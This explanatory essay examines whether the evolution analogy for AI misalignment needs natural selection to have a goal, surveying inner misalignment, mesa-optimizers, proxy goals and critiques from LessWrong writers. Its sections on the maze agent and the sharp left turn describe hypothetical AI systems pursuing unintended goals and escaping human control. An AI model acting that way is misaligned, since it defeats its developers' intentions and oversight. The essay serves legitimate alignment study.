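# Does the evolution analogy for AI misalignment need natural selection to have a goal?

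## What does the comparison with human evolution claim?

The evolution analogy is an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Natural selection shaped humans according to how well they passed on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting sweet food, sex, friendship and music, and many now choose to have few children or none. Developers shape AI systems by a process that resembles natural selection in some respects, so proponents of the analogy conclude that AI systems may also end up wanting something other than what their training favoured. The comparison goes back to essays from 2007 and remains central to debates about AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Some critics reply that natural selection has no goal for humans to depart from.

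### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007), an essay now archived on the online forum LessWrong, uses the rattlesnake's rattle as an example. Snakes with slightly better rattles probably survived more often, perhaps because predators kept away from the sound, so the genes that build such rattles became more common in the next generation. Even a tiny advantage can make a variant common. In the simplest model, if carriers of a variant leave 1% more surviving offspring than other animals, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation. A variant that starts in one animal in a thousand will spread to half the population in about 700 generations.

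Natural selection has no foresight. The light-sensitive cells of the human retina sit behind the nerves that serve them, which leaves a blind spot where the nerves leave the eye. An engineer would put the nerves behind the cells. The backward arrangement has persisted because no single mutation could reverse it, and an animal with a half-reversed retina would be blind.

An organism's fitness is its reproductive success, roughly the number of its surviving offspring. That count misses something, because a gene can also spread through the relatives of its bearer, who are likely to carry copies of it. Inclusive genetic fitness is a measure of reproductive success that counts a bearer's own offspring plus its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition under which a gene for helping a relative will spread:

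rb > c

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Yudkowsky's example is a gene whose bearer gives up one unit of resources so that a brother receives three. If each unit is worth the same in offspring, then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost, and the gene spreads. For a first cousin, rb is only 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene declines. Relatedness concerns variation within a breeding population, where a variant that one sister carries has an even chance of turning up in the other. It does not measure the total share of DNA that two animals have in common, which can be high even between species. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human genes, as Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007).

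### Gradient descent, loss and the two kinds of misalignment

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Developers do not set the weights by hand. They choose a loss, which is a number computed from the model's outputs that training pushes down, and they run gradient descent (SGD), a method that repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error on sampled data. For a single weight w and a loss L, each step is

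new w = w − (step size) × (slope of L at w)

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight, w, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. Let the loss be the squared error, (2w − 6)². With w = 1, the model outputs 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The second moves w to 2.28 and the loss falls to about 2.07. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and gradient descent computes a slope for each of them on every batch of text. In reinforcement learning, developers score outcomes with a reward, and training adjusts the model to increase the reward.

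Fitness and loss play the same role in the comparison. Each is a criterion that determines which variants or weight changes stay, whether or not anyone intends it.

A criterion applies only under the conditions of selection or training. Machine-learning researchers call a later change in those conditions distribution shift. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards, so training does not favour one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may steer skilfully to a red object. In the second case,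 it is still competent but no longer pursues the goal it appeared to have in training.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two gaps that can arise between designers and the systems they build. Outer misalignment is a gap between what the designers intend and the loss they wrote down. Inner misalignment is a gap between that loss and the goal the model learned. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever an AI system does something good. If the system comes to value button presses, it has learned the criterion faithfully, but the criterion was a poor statement of what the developer wanted, so the failure is outer. If it comes to value something that merely accompanied the reward during training, as redness accompanied doors, the failure is inner. Nobody wrote down fitness as a specification for human beings, so outer misalignment has no obvious counterpart in human evolution, and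 the comparison concerns inner misalignment.

### Sweet taste, contraception and the argument

Sweetness in nature signals sugar, so foragers who could taste it could judge a plant's calories from a quick sample before spending effort on gathering and processing it, according to an article in the anthropology magazine *Sapiens*. Those who were better at finding calories lived longer and had more surviving children. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that human taste buds have stayed the same while food has changed. A scoop of ice cream now holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have found. A modern person who likes chocolate may eat too much of it, gain weight, find fewer partners and have fewer children. Someone deliberately aiming for inclusive genetic fitness would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

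Yudkowsky credits the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides with the general idea that organisms carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than working out what would help now. Sweetness is a proxy for fitness, meaning that it correlated with fitness during selection but can stop doing so later.

Contraception is the starker example because it directly separates sex from reproduction. Sex can be pleasurable even when it cannot lead to a child. But contraception does not always reduce the number of surviving children, since a couple who space out their births may raise more of them than a couple who do not. A decision to have no children at all, which Hubinger and colleagues mention, is the clear case.

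Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that selection did not produce people who simply want to maximise their fitness partly because no ancestral brain could have used such a desire. Inclusive fitness is an abstract concept that nobody held before the twentieth century, and an animal cannot work out that eating sugar in autumn leads to fat in winter and offspring the following summer. Brains with rewards close to behaviour, such as a pleasant taste, promoted fitness without any such reasoning. When hominids later became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already found rewarding.

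With these examples in place, the standard argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection produced humans under one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans came to pursue proxies for fitness, such as sweetness and sexual pleasure, and did not come to pursue fitness itself.
3. When ancestral conditions gave way to modern ones, the proxies came apart from fitness, and humans went on pursuing the proxies.
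4. Gradient descent is like natural selection in the respects that produced this result: changes stay because of their measured effects, and nothing in the process ensures that the product will take the criterion as its own goal.
5. So an AI system that gradient descent has made generally capable may well pursue proxies for its training criterion, and may go on pursuing them when conditions change.
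6. A system far more capable than people, pursuing something that its designers did not intend, could do catastrophic harm.
7. So building such systems by gradient descent is dangerous.

The phrase "may well" covers claims of different strengths. Some authors use the human case to show that such an outcome is possible, and others to show that we should expect it.

### From the 2007 essays to the 2025 book

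Yudkowsky insisted from the start that evolution has no goal, so critics who raise this objection are repeating his own point. In *An Alien God* he mocks the idea of an "Evolution Fairy" who surveys nature and decides which genes would be a good idea. Genes that replicate more often become more frequent, he writes, "like water flowing downhill". He also denies that evolution is a single process, because each reproducing population has its own, and the changes in foxes and in rabbits work against each other. He calls the maker of living things the "blind idiot God", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. But he still places evolution closer to a god than to random noise, because selection, unlike mutation, is not random.

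*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* contains a more careful version of the denial. Yudkowsky argues there that a screwdriver's purpose exists in its designer's mind, not in the screwdriver itself. Taste buds had no designer, only a long series of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and reproduced, which people shorten to "Evolution did it." LessWrong's reference entry on *Adaptation executors* more bluntly describes evolution as "just a historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced.

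*Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same month, is full of the opposite vocabulary. It describes the blind idiot god as "obsessed" with inclusive fitness and as having a "single monomaniacal goal", which "splintered into a thousand shards of desire" when brains appeared. The tone is playful, and Yudkowsky also uses the drier term "optimization criterion" for this goal. All three essays are about why humans are not fitness-maximisers, and he draws no conclusion about AI in any of them.

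Hubinger and colleagues put the comparison into the language of machine learning. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it holds water in without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one. When a training process (the "base optimizer") produces a model that is itself an optimizer, they call that model a "mesa-optimizer". They use human evolution as an example. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms according to an objective function, inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out inherited routines, but human brains also search for ways to reach goals, and the objective in the brain is not "evolution's objective".

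Hubinger and colleagues' definition fits gradient descent, where a computer calculates the loss at every step, more easily than natural selection, where nothing computes fitness. But in a footnote they call the comparison with human evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also dropped an older term, "optimization daemons", partly because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations.

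The comparison plays a larger part in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to work far outside its training conditions while its good behaviour fails to carry over. His "central analogy" is the apes that became human. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have done either for the sake of inclusive fitness, because they could not understand it. Their descendants do understand it, but they still have not adopted it as their reason for eating or having sex, and they have invented condoms. Soares does not attribute an aim to natural selection, which he writes stumbled into general intelligence with "no understanding, foresight, or steering".

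Yudkowsky supplied a mechanism for the same prediction in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that he first published in 2022. He argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but does not correct a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case, however far the two diverge elsewhere. Capability should therefore generalise better than alignment. His wording about evolution is the least guarded of all these texts. He calls fitness both the "outer loss function" and the "outer-optimization goal", and says humans "broke alignment" with it long after farming began, in a quick burst of technology that included contraception. He treats humans as the only observed case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence, so he thinks other differences between evolution and training should not easily outweigh this evidence.

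Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The comparison with evolution appears in the fourth chapter, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" according to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, and it emphasizes unpredictability. As critics of the book summarize it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, nobody could easily have foreseen that humans would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails, and it will be just as hard to foresee how trained AI systems will later behave.

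In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two processes more fully. They describe both as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", but concede large differences. Natural selection has to build a whole brain from a genome of about 750 megabytes and can add only a handful of bits of information per generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and takes in far more from each batch of data. They expect this difference to make human-like kindness less likely in AI, because real friendliness may have been a simple way for a small genome to make an animal that others would trust. On another page, *Human Values Are Contingent*, they do give natural selection an engineer's hope that a species will reliably pursue one particular outcome, but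 they introduce it with the words "if we imagine".

### What standard did humans depart from?

These authors deny that evolution has a mind but still describe humans as having gone against it. Any such description assumes a standard. A soldier who defects leaves a side, and a friend who betrays someone owed that person loyalty. The phrase "misaligned with evolution" is more neutral, but it also requires something for human wants to be out of line with. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an agent pursues and a stated standard, so a claim of misalignment means little until the speaker names the standard.

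The two obvious standards for judging an AI system's alignment are the designers' intention and the loss. For humans the usual standard is inclusive genetic fitness, but that choice is open to dispute. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist suggests describing human evolution in more detail. She says selection shaped people to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Human desires look much closer to what selection favoured when judged by that list than when judged by the number of gene copies.

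Fitness can also enter the argument as a measure that an observer applies to the outcome, as the criterion that shaped human brains, or as a goal that natural selection had. The critique *The Evolution Argument Sucks* calls natural selection's lack of a goal the "obvious" problem, but it also includes a version of the argument that uses a loss function instead of a goal. The question is whether the step from human evolution to AI requires fitness to have been natural selection's goal, or whether a criterion that was nobody's goal would be enough.

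## What do critics mean when they say evolution has no goal?

Critics who say that evolution has no goal may be making any of four claims:

- No mind wanted humans to reproduce, so humans betrayed nobody when they came to want other things.
- Nobody wrote down an objective for natural selection, as developers write down a loss.
- The traits that natural selection favours keep changing, so it has no single target.
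- Fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. The target, if there is one, is the trait.

Each of these can be true without the others. A farmer who breeds from the calmest cows each year has a mind and a steady target but may never write anything down. A developer may write down a loss and replace it a week later. *Evolution*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, takes the view that these critics reject. It says evolution has "a single clear criterion", relative reproductive fitness.

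### No mind wanted humans to reproduce

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, posted in January 2026, the LessWrong user peralice says that evolution is not a person and does not have goals. Two months earlier, another user, Michik, argued that a small difference in growth rates is enough for one kind of thing to take over in the long run, without anybody aiming for that.

Critics are right that evolution has no goal, and Yudkowsky was saying so in 2007. It follows that humans cannot have betrayed or disobeyed evolution, but the standard argument does not depend on their having done so. peralice concedes this, writing that most people who use the analogy sense the problem and so ask their readers to imagine a goal that evolution is working towards. A loss function can replace the imaginary goal. The argument is then that evolution is analogous to a loss function, that humans do not want to minimize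 that loss, and that AI systems will therefore not want to minimize theirs. peralice still thinks the argument fails, but for other reasons, such as the differences between evolution and the way developers train AI.

One commenter on the post replied that gradient descent has no goals either, since it merely performs the optimization. The people who start a training run do have goals, but the commenter compared them to a hypothetical alien who seeded the Earth with the first replicator four billion years ago, and dismissed both as irrelevant. Even if such an alien had existed and had wanted a planet full of creatures devoted to reproduction, natural selection would have worked the same way, and humans would have ended up with the same desires. The alien would have had a reason to be disappointed in us, but its wishes would not help explain how we got those desires.

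The comparison does understate how much control developers have. They choose the loss function and the data, watch the results and can start again, whereas the alien planted a replicator and left. This control may make AI systems easier to align than humans were, and developers would have it even if training and evolution were equally mindless.

Critics who deny that evolution has a mind can still accept a weaker notion of purpose. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry writes that a moth with deceptive markings has no idea what it is doing and that its genes have no conscious intentions. He still says the genes have "interests", because their future prevalence depends on whether the deception works. He argues that a deployed language model that deceives someone has no such interests, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

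### Nobody wrote down an objective

Michik also contrasts evolution, which is untargeted, with AI systems, which have goals because people explicitly define their utility functions. A reader of Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* objected to the analogy on similar grounds. The reader argued that training an image classifier directly improves the number of pictures it gets right, whereas fitness is more like a theoretical fiction, which biologists define in different ways for different purposes.

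The reader's example was the difference between absolute and relative fitness. Suppose genotype A multiplies by 1.2 each generation and genotype B by 1.5. These are their absolute fitnesses. Both are growing, but B will crowd out A, so biologists usually care about relative fitness, which they often calculate by dividing each value by the highest one. This gives A a relative fitness of 0.8 and B a relative fitness of 1. If a mutant then appears that multiplies by 1.6, B's relative fitness drops to about 0.94, although B is breeding exactly as before. A loss function has no such ambiguity, because it is a definite piece of code and everyone who runs it on the same outputs gets the same number.

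This difference is real, but a criterion can operate without anyone writing it down. A hard winter kills more of the thinly furred animals in a population whether or not a biologist has chosen a definition of fitness. B also crowds out A under either definition, because dividing both numbers by 1.5 leaves their ratio unchanged.

Michik's contrast also conflates the training process with the model it produces. Developers define the loss that training minimizes, but the dispute is about whether the trained model will pursue that objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the agent could learn to seek red things even though someone had specified a reward for reaching doors.

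Because evolution has no written objective, people who argue about its criterion can misstate it. peralice objects to the idea, which the post attributes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among others, that genes have the "goal" of making as many copies of a molecule as possible. DNA takes up a tiny part of most animals' resources, so an animal could easily duplicate its genome several more times in every cell. This would multiply the molecules without making the animal any fitter. Human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei, and the DNA in them. Natural selection concerns the gene in Gregor Mendel's older sense, a unit of heredity that spreads when more individuals carry it.

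The correction affects how far humans seem to have strayed. Some proponents of the analogy say that people may care about passing on their traits but not about their genes as such. In reply, peralice says that propagating one's genes, in Mendel's sense, means passing on traits, and that many people do want that. A commenter answered that the number of babies people have is easy to measure, and is far better than chance would produce but far worse than the optimum. The commenter thought that calling this aligned or misaligned seemed a matter of interpretation.

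### The traits that selection favours keep changing

The writer Kaj Sotala makes the fullest case that evolution has no single target. In a November 2023 LessWrong post, he argued that the phrase "evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness" is technically incorrect shorthand. His first reason is that the traits selection favours change. Most peppered moths in England were once pale, which hid them from birds. When industrial soot blackened some cities, dark moths were better hidden and became common there. When the pollution cleared, pale moths became most common again. A mathematical description of this process would show selection favouring light colour, then dark, then light.

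Some traits go through such reversals without any outside change. Sotala takes an example from an evolutionary biology textbook, in which some bacteria produce a toxin that kills other bacteria and an antidote that protects themselves. Making each takes energy. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin is worth the energy because it kills competitors. Once they have taken over, every survivor has the antidote, so the toxin no longer kills any of them, and bacteria that stop making it have more energy to reproduce. After those bacteria have spread, the antidote is useless, and selection removes it too. The population then has no defence, and a bacterium that makes both has an advantage again.

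Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a variant depends on how common it is. It can lower the average fitness of a population. In another of Sotala's textbook examples, some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Growing trunks uses energy that could have gone into fruit. When every plant has a trunk, the trees shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

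The trees show that natural selection does not reliably improve a population's average reproduction. At each stage, though, the plants that spread were the ones that left more descendants than their rivals. Sotala concludes more broadly that AI systems should be more likely than humans to do what they were selected to do. His reason is that someone who trains an AI to classify pictures keeps the criterion constant, whereas the criterion in evolution effectively changes at random.

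Leo Gao, an AI researcher, wrote the first long reply. He agreed that fitness is "not a single stationary thing" and that most picture classifiers have a steadier objective. But he denied that the argument about misalignment needs a stationary target, and he pointed to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which AI systems train with or against one another. AlphaGo, for example, learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. Early in training, it might earn rewards with a tactic that beats weak opponents, but the tactic stops working once its opponents have all learned the defence.

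Sotala answered that AlphaGo is still rewarded for winning and only its methods change. He thought the bacteria were more like a Go program rewarded for winning until it won consistently, then for losing until it lost consistently, and then for winning again. He anticipated the objection that bacteria likewise always gain by reproducing, and replied that rewards in Go keep shaping the program's "mind" towards a winning board, whereas evolution gave humans a mixture of motives, some close to reproduction, such as wanting surviving children, and others remote from it, such as wanting to produce great art. Gao doubted that AlphaGo was so different, suspecting that it too had many separate drives for different situations in Go and did little abstract reasoning about how to win. Sotala expected the same, but thought those drives would still all aim at winning.

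Gao has the stronger argument about the target. A bacterium that drops the toxin spreads because it leaves more descendants than its competitors at that moment, and the same was true of one that took it up. Rewarding a Go program for losing would correspond to a period in which bacteria spread by leaving fewer descendants, which cannot happen. Sotala's point about motives concerns how humans turned out, and it is compatible with selection's criterion having stayed the same throughout.

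Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by redescribing the changing traits as a single conditional rule. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection stops favouring long fur and starts favouring short fur. But in both places, the commenter argued, selection also favours the rule "if cold, long fur; otherwise, short fur", and some animals do follow such rules. In principle, one could "unroll" inclusive fitness into an enormous strategy that specifies the best trait for every environment, and selection would always favour that strategy.

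This works better as a description than as a prediction about real animals. A population that never experiences warm weather is under no pressure to keep the warm half of the rule, and the commenter accepted that unused adaptations decay. Complexity also limits what can evolve. A dragonfly could not pursue inclusive fitness deliberately, because a brain capable of the idea would need more space and energy than a dragonfly's way of life allows. The commenter thought that animals end up with particular traits instead of a general concern for fitness because of these limits, not because of any difference in what selection was "trying" to do. Selection always favours everything that gives the same results as the criterion under current conditions, just as the maze training favoured seeking doors and seeking red objects equally. On this view, reinforcement learning for human values would produce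 the simplest way to match those values on the training data, so Sotala's optimism about AI would not follow.

In a November 2024 essay, *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled raises a different doubt about the single target. Evolution produced bacteria and trees as well as humans, and by some ways of counting they make up much more of life than humans do. What evolution as a whole selects for may therefore depend on how much weight we give each kind of organism. A commenter asked why this should matter to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument concerns the one lineage that led to humans. Tailcalled's objection does weaken broad claims about the goal of evolution as a whole. But human brains arose through differences in survival and reproduction among human ancestors, and the number of trees has no bearing on those differences.

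### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala's other reason concerns what fitness is. He imagines breeding peppered moths to be pale. For simplicity, he considers only one colour gene, which has a light and a dark version, or allele. Each of the 100 moths has two copies of the gene, and 60% of all the copies are light. All the moths with two light alleles look pale enough to breed. So do 75% of those with one of each and 50% of those with two dark alleles, perhaps because other genes or the environment also affect colour. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

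| Moth's alleles | Moths | Share that breed | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The next generation's share of light alleles is 5,400 / 8,000 = 0.675, up from 0.6. The original moths had 120 light copies (two in each of 36 moths and one in each of 48) and 80 dark ones. Dividing the copies passed on by the original copies gives the fitness of each allele:

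light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The average fitness over all 200 copies is 40. The light allele's fitness is 45/40 = 1.125 times the average, and its share grows by exactly that factor, from 0.6 to 0.675. Average fitness also rises as pale moths become more common. If the breeder applies the same rule to the next generation, with random mating, about 84 of every 100 moths will breed, compared with 80 in the first generation.

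Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that this breeder is optimizing for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the fitness values of 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeding favours one allele over the other. Fitness would measure this whatever the breeder preferred. If the breeder had liked dark moths and reversed the percentages, all the moths with two dark alleles would have bred, along with 75% of the mixed ones and 50% of those with two light alleles. The dark allele would then have had a fitness of 42.5 and the light allele 30. Whatever the breeder picks is fitter by definition, so a breeder told to "breed for fitness" would not know which moths to pick. Sotala adds that the equations are the same when birds choose the moths, and he concludes that natural selection, too, optimizes for particular traits, with fitness measuring how strongly it does so.

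Gao accepted the description of the breeder and the point about the equations but denied that the two cases are equivalent, because the causes run in different directions. A breeder can choose a colour at random and then arrange the moths' lives so that this colour brings the most offspring. In nature, the environment is what varies at random, and the favoured colour depends on it. If moths drifted between light and dark in ways unrelated to survival and reproduction, Gao wrote, there would be little reason to describe these colours as what selection optimizes.

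Suppose soot blackens the trees around the breeder's shed. The breeder keeps choosing pale moths, but in the woods outside, birds can now see pale moths more easily, so selection starts to favour dark ones. The breeder's taste for pale moths explains what happens in the shed both before and after the soot. In the woods, selection for a single colour doesn't explain both periods, but the effect of colour on survival and reproduction does. Sotala's arithmetic cannot show this difference, because it starts from how many moths of each kind breed and leaves out why.

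The philosophy of biology gives Sotala some support. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can serve as a measure of the intensity of selection. The basic theory of evolution therefore does not need to mention fitness. *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, by the philosopher Ciprian Jeler, contrasts two kinds of definition. Fitness-centred definitions make selection depend on differences in fitness, while trait-centred definitions hold that selection occurs when differences in some trait cause differences in reproductive success. Fitness-centred definitions usually treat fitness as an organism's ability to survive and reproduce, rather than the number of offspring it happens to have. This avoids Sotala's circularity, since an animal with a high ability to reproduce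 may still die young in a rockfall.

Jeler prefers the trait-centred definitions, partly because of a hypothetical case from the philosopher Elliott Sober. One type of animal is more vulnerable to disease and another is more vulnerable to predators. Suppose disease kills 30 in every 100 of the first type and 10 in every 100 of the second, while predators kill 10 of the first and 30 of the second. Sixty of each survive, and the types are alike in all other relevant ways. Their overall fitness is equal, so a fitness-centred definition implies that no selection is taking place. Yet disease is selecting against one type and predators against the other. Fitness adds up the effects of all an animal's traits, and here those effects cancel out.

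If Jeler is right, traits are the causes and fitness summarizes their effects, much as Sotala says. But the trait-centred definition still counts a difference in a trait as selection only if it affects reproductive success, so it keeps the standard that the evolution analogy uses. Some biologists also give fitness a larger role. In *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*, Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues look for a concept of fitness that would clarify in what sense selection improves the design of organisms.

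The claim that fitness is only a measure also has a close parallel in AI training, as another commenter on Sotala's essay noticed. In REINFORCE, a simple method of reinforcement learning, an update has roughly this form:

new weights = old weights + (step size) × (reward) × (direction that makes the action more likely)

A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them where they were, and a negative reward makes the action less likely. The commenter concluded that reward measures the strength of an update and is not the target of selection. Strictly, the update is multiplied by the total of later rewards, and newer methods are more complicated. Ordinary gradient descent on a loss differs somewhat, because each step follows the slope of the loss. But if the point about measures means that evolution has no target, then at least some AI training has none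 either, and the two sides of the analogy remain alike.

### Do humans still pursue what selection favoured?

Sotala uses both arguments to change the standard for judging humans. If selection favoured particular traits, we should ask whether people still have them, and he thinks they mostly do. Selection gave humans desires to have sex, have children and look after them, among many others, and people have always weighed these desires against one another. People were limiting how many children they had long before modern contraception. Sotala cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% had or wanted them.

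He infers that an AI trained to care about human values would resemble humans whom selection shaped to care about their offspring, and that this kind of caring has lasted well as human abilities grew. He offers this cautiously because he distrusts arguments by analogy in general. In the discussion with Gao, he also accepted a weak version of the evolution argument, in which goals may drift by an unknown amount when conditions change. He objected only to the strong version, in which the change would be catastrophic by default.

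One commenter answered Sotala with the example of sperm banks. A man who donates regularly can have hundreds of children with almost no sacrifice, yet few of the men who could do this ever try. By the commenter's reckoning, they are passing up a fitness gain of more than 10,000%, and they can work this out for themselves. Sotala replied that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating. He is correct, but this does little to help his case, because the analogy is about what happens to evolved desires when something new appears. A missed opportunity of this size is a large gap between human behaviour and reproductive success, whatever name we give to the target.

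Another reader asked how Sotala's view could ever make a false prediction. If someone says that evolution selected people to have two eyeballs, people do have two eyeballs. The traits that spread through a population are the ones its members have, so humans will nearly always meet a standard based on those traits. Sotala's claim could turn out false when he names a trait in advance, such as caring for one's children, and asks whether it has survived a change in conditions. It often has, which is evidence that selection can produce lasting concern for particular things. This doesn't show how closely such concerns will track reproduction when conditions change again.

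### Which of the claims survive?

Critics are right that no mind wanted humans to reproduce and that nobody wrote down an objective. Humans therefore betrayed no one, and they had no designer's intention or coded loss to depart from. Critics are also right that selection has no single target among particular traits, such as colour in moths or toxin in bacteria, but these traits all come and go for the same reason, which is their effect on reproduction. Critics who say fitness is only a measure are right about counts of offspring, and they may be right that traits are the real causes, but those traits still spread because of how they affect reproduction. So a criterion shaped humans even though it was no one's goal, and we can compare what humans want with that criterion.

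## Which versions of the argument need selection to have a goal?

Natural selection and AI training differ in many ways. For example, evolution took millions of years while training takes months, and developers have goals while natural selection has none. Most such differences don't weaken a comparison. Whether natural selection's lack of a goal weakens this one depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

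### When does a difference damage an analogy?

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid took the Earth as his source and the other planets as his targets. He argued that they might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons.

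Such an argument can't be judged by counting similarities and differences, because a real similarity may have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Bartha gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). "Has the same colour as" relates swans to one another in the same logical way that "has the same length as" relates line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to think that line segments of one length do too.

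In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed that, within the source, the features that the two cases share must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She also ruled out an analogy if the target turned out to lack something essential to the source, meaning, roughly, something causally close to those shared features. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction partly by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. A fluid is conserved, so whatever enters a pipe must either come out or stay inside. Heat turned out not to be conserved, since friction can produce it. Hesse held that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

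Bartha thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict, because the features that matter vary with the conclusion. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so it is reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. As Bartha explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), a critic should first identify the critical factors, the features essential to the source's connection to the outcome. The argument passes if the target shares at least one critical factor and is not known to lack any, even if it differs from the source in other ways.

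Deciding which factors are critical can take a long time. Kenny Easwaran's review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha's 2010 book, follows Reid's argument through later research on Mars. Life on Earth needs liquid water and an atmosphere, so the discovery that Mars lacked them seriously weakened the argument, until scientists found that Mars had both several billion years ago. The cold of Mars seemed to weaken it too, but then biologists found life in the ice and rocks of Antarctica. The small size of the Martian moons seemed irrelevant until some scientists suggested that life on Earth began in tide pools, since the moons of Mars are too small to have raised tides.

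For Bartha, an argument that passes the test shows that an idea is plausible in the sense of deserving investigation, but does not assign it a probability. Charles Darwin claimed little more for his comparison of natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that it, along with what was known about the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree" and so worth testing. Breeders have purposes and nature has none, but a population changes when some animals leave more offspring than others, whether the cause is a breeder or a cold winter.

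We can apply the same test to the evolution analogy by replacing each premise of the form "evolution wanted X" with "variants spread or died out according to X". If the new premise is true and still supports the conclusion, the goal was only a figure of speech. If the conclusion no longer follows, that version of the argument needs selection to have a goal.

### The possibility and mechanism versions

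The least ambitious version of the argument concludes only that something can happen:

1. Evolution wanted humans to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not have inclusive genetic fitness as their goal.
3. So a process can favour one thing and produce agents that pursue another.

The first premise is false if read literally, but the conclusion still follows if we replace it with the true claim that variants among human ancestors spread or died out according to their effect on inclusive genetic fitness. The second premise can be modest too, because a single counterexample refutes the assumption that agents always want whatever their makers or their history selected for, however far humans have strayed. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares claims only that people do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. Even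 the hostile *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this version, and peralice thinks it is about as strong an argument as evolution can supply.

The mechanism version adds an account of how the gap arises:

1. Evolution wanted humans to reproduce, so it gave them desires for things that led to reproduction, such as sex and sweet food.
2. Under ancestral conditions these desires served its purpose, so evolution had no reason to replace them with a desire for fitness itself.
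3. Conditions changed, the desires remained, and satisfying them no longer led so reliably to reproduction.
4. Gradient descent also has no reason to prefer one goal over another when both give the same results in training.
5. So an AI system can learn to pursue a proxy, and a later change in conditions can separate the proxy from the training criterion.

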